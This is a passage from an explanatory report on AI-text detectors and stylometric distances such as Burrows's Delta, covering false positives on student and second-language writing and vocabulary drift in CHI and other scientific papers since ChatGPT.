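| **Log-rank** | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same corrections made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, although a person had written every version. But the differences between detectors are far larger than the effect of editing. Park and colleagues used each detector as published, and one that flags every manuscript clearly has the wrong cut-off for academic prose. The near-zero rates don't prove that a detector is good either, since the test included no machine text.

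None of these detectors is a word-frequency distance, so the rates do not apply to Delta or the 1-gram distance. But they show that a cut-off set on one group of writers can fail badly on another. An analyst who expects texts by second-language writers should include some in the human reference set and calculate their false-positive rate separately.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers in its own detector's results only for texts under 300 words, the company's recommended minimum. The evidence that detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's is still anecdotal.

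Unfamiliar genres cause the same problem. The forensic review cites false-positive rates of up to about 8% for some types of medical informatics journal. The remedy is again to use matched references.

### Students

O'Sullivan argues that a teacher cannot avoid the problem of the wrong reference group by comparing an essay with the same student's earlier work, because students "are not stylistically coherent subjects". O'Sullivan lists illness, anxiety and distraction among the things that disturb their style.

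The French novels support this argument, since even 10,000-word extracts by one professional writer, Lamartine, were further apart than extracts by different authors usually are. A student who writes 500-word essays and has spent a year learning to write better will be even harder to match with their earlier work, and the students who have learned the most may show the largest change.

O'Sullivan calls stylometry "wholly inadequate as the sole basis for accusation" and describes the failure as ethical as well as technical. O'Sullivan bases this argument on how students write rather than on measured error rates for them. Those rates would have to be very low to answer the objection, because an innocent student has little way to disprove an accusation based on a text distance.

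Limited use of detectors may still be justified, because teachers and admissions officers already suspect some texts on instinct, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong. A detector with a known error rate could be fairer. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false-positive rates when only a verdict of "AI" counted. When "mixed" verdicts and less confident verdicts also counted, GPTZero's rate rose tenfold. The rate per applicant was higher than the rate per essay. If a detector wrongly flags one essay in 1,000, about one in 200 honest applicants who each submit five essays will have at least one flagged.

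A detector should therefore be used only to look for text that a machine wrote entirely. Its error rate should be measured on writers like those being checked, and a flag should lead to a conversation about the work that includes drafts and notes. Estimates for a whole school or journal are safer, because the analyst can correct them for known error rates and doesn't have to accuse any individual. A word distance is better suited to these group estimates than to checking individuals, since it is about 80% accurate on short essays.

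### Models and human writing both change

The analyst's reference texts, both machine-written and human-written, go out of date because new versions of a model write differently from the old ones and people's writing changes too.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve", a well-known sign of ChatGPT, occurred 0.07 times per 10,000 tokens in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Of 17 words that an earlier study had linked to AI, 11 more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at double their old rate in 2026. A list of telltale words from 2024 would therefore miss much of the machine-generated text of 2026.

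Kosch and colleagues think words such as "delve" became less common because newer models stopped using them. They doubt that authors began avoiding them, because only some of the words declined. But authors would also avoid only the notorious ones, so the pattern fits both explanations. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall of "delve" in 2.5 million papers, and they consider both causes plausible.

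Bekkerman and colleagues examined 14,484 common words. After 2022, 796 of them surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199, including "good" and "happen", declined. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. In total, about 7% of the common words changed, which is the more relevant share for a text distance. The researchers compare the changed words with the full vocabulary of tens of millions of distinct words and call them a negligible part of it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports significant changes in 13% of a larger vocabulary, but some of these changes reflect shifts in topic, such as "prompt" becoming more common and "embedding" less common.

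The frequencies of function words, on which Delta relies most, have changed too. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier on the rates of 157 function words to tell CHI papers of 2021–2023 from those of 2024–2026. It reached an area under the curve of 0.864, compared with 0.581 for a similar split at 2014, when no comparable change had occurred. "Across", "while" and "beyond" became more common, and "of", "a" and "is" less common. These frequencies changed partly because authors now pack nouns together, writing "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface".

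The researchers also computed Burrows's Delta between whole years, using equal numbers of papers from each. The distance between 2016 and 2026 was 1.365, the largest for any ten-year span in the conference's history, followed by 1.124 between 1982 and 1992. From 2021 onwards, neighbouring years were typically 0.76 apart, and much of that distance is probably due to chance, since each year was represented by only 29 papers at a time. A paper from 2026 will therefore look unusual beside human papers from 2016, whoever wrote it. Using human papers from the year before would do little harm.

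Language models only partly explain why words in CHI papers have become longer. The increase began around 2021, before authors could have used ChatGPT. The conference also nearly tripled in size in these years and replaced its page limit with a word limit. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change that was already under way.

Whatever the cause, the change makes a useful sign of machine text less reliable. Word variety in CHI papers, on a measure designed not to depend on length, rose by 19% between the two three-year periods. A detector that learned from older papers to treat varied vocabulary as a sign of machine text would flag more and more of the new ones.

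Changes in boilerplate text can look like changes in writing. Health and life-science papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but the trend disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data and authors' contributions. In the CHI study, the phrases that the 2020 papers shared most often came from a copyright notice. An analyst who tracks distances over several years has to clean each year's files separately, because publishers change their templates.

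Papers from 2024 onwards are partly machine-written, so they cannot show how far people have adopted the models' vocabulary. Unscripted speech is a better test, and *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports that words models overuse have become moderately more common in unscripted spoken English. "Surpass" rose significantly, but "delve" did not. Some of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have amplified an existing trend. In news writing, where people may be using models directly, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words had become more common over time while comparable ordinary words had not.

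If people keep picking up the models' words, even essays handwritten in exams will move closer to the machine samples. The analyst can keep up only by regularly collecting new human and machine texts, recording their dates, and resetting the cut-off each time.
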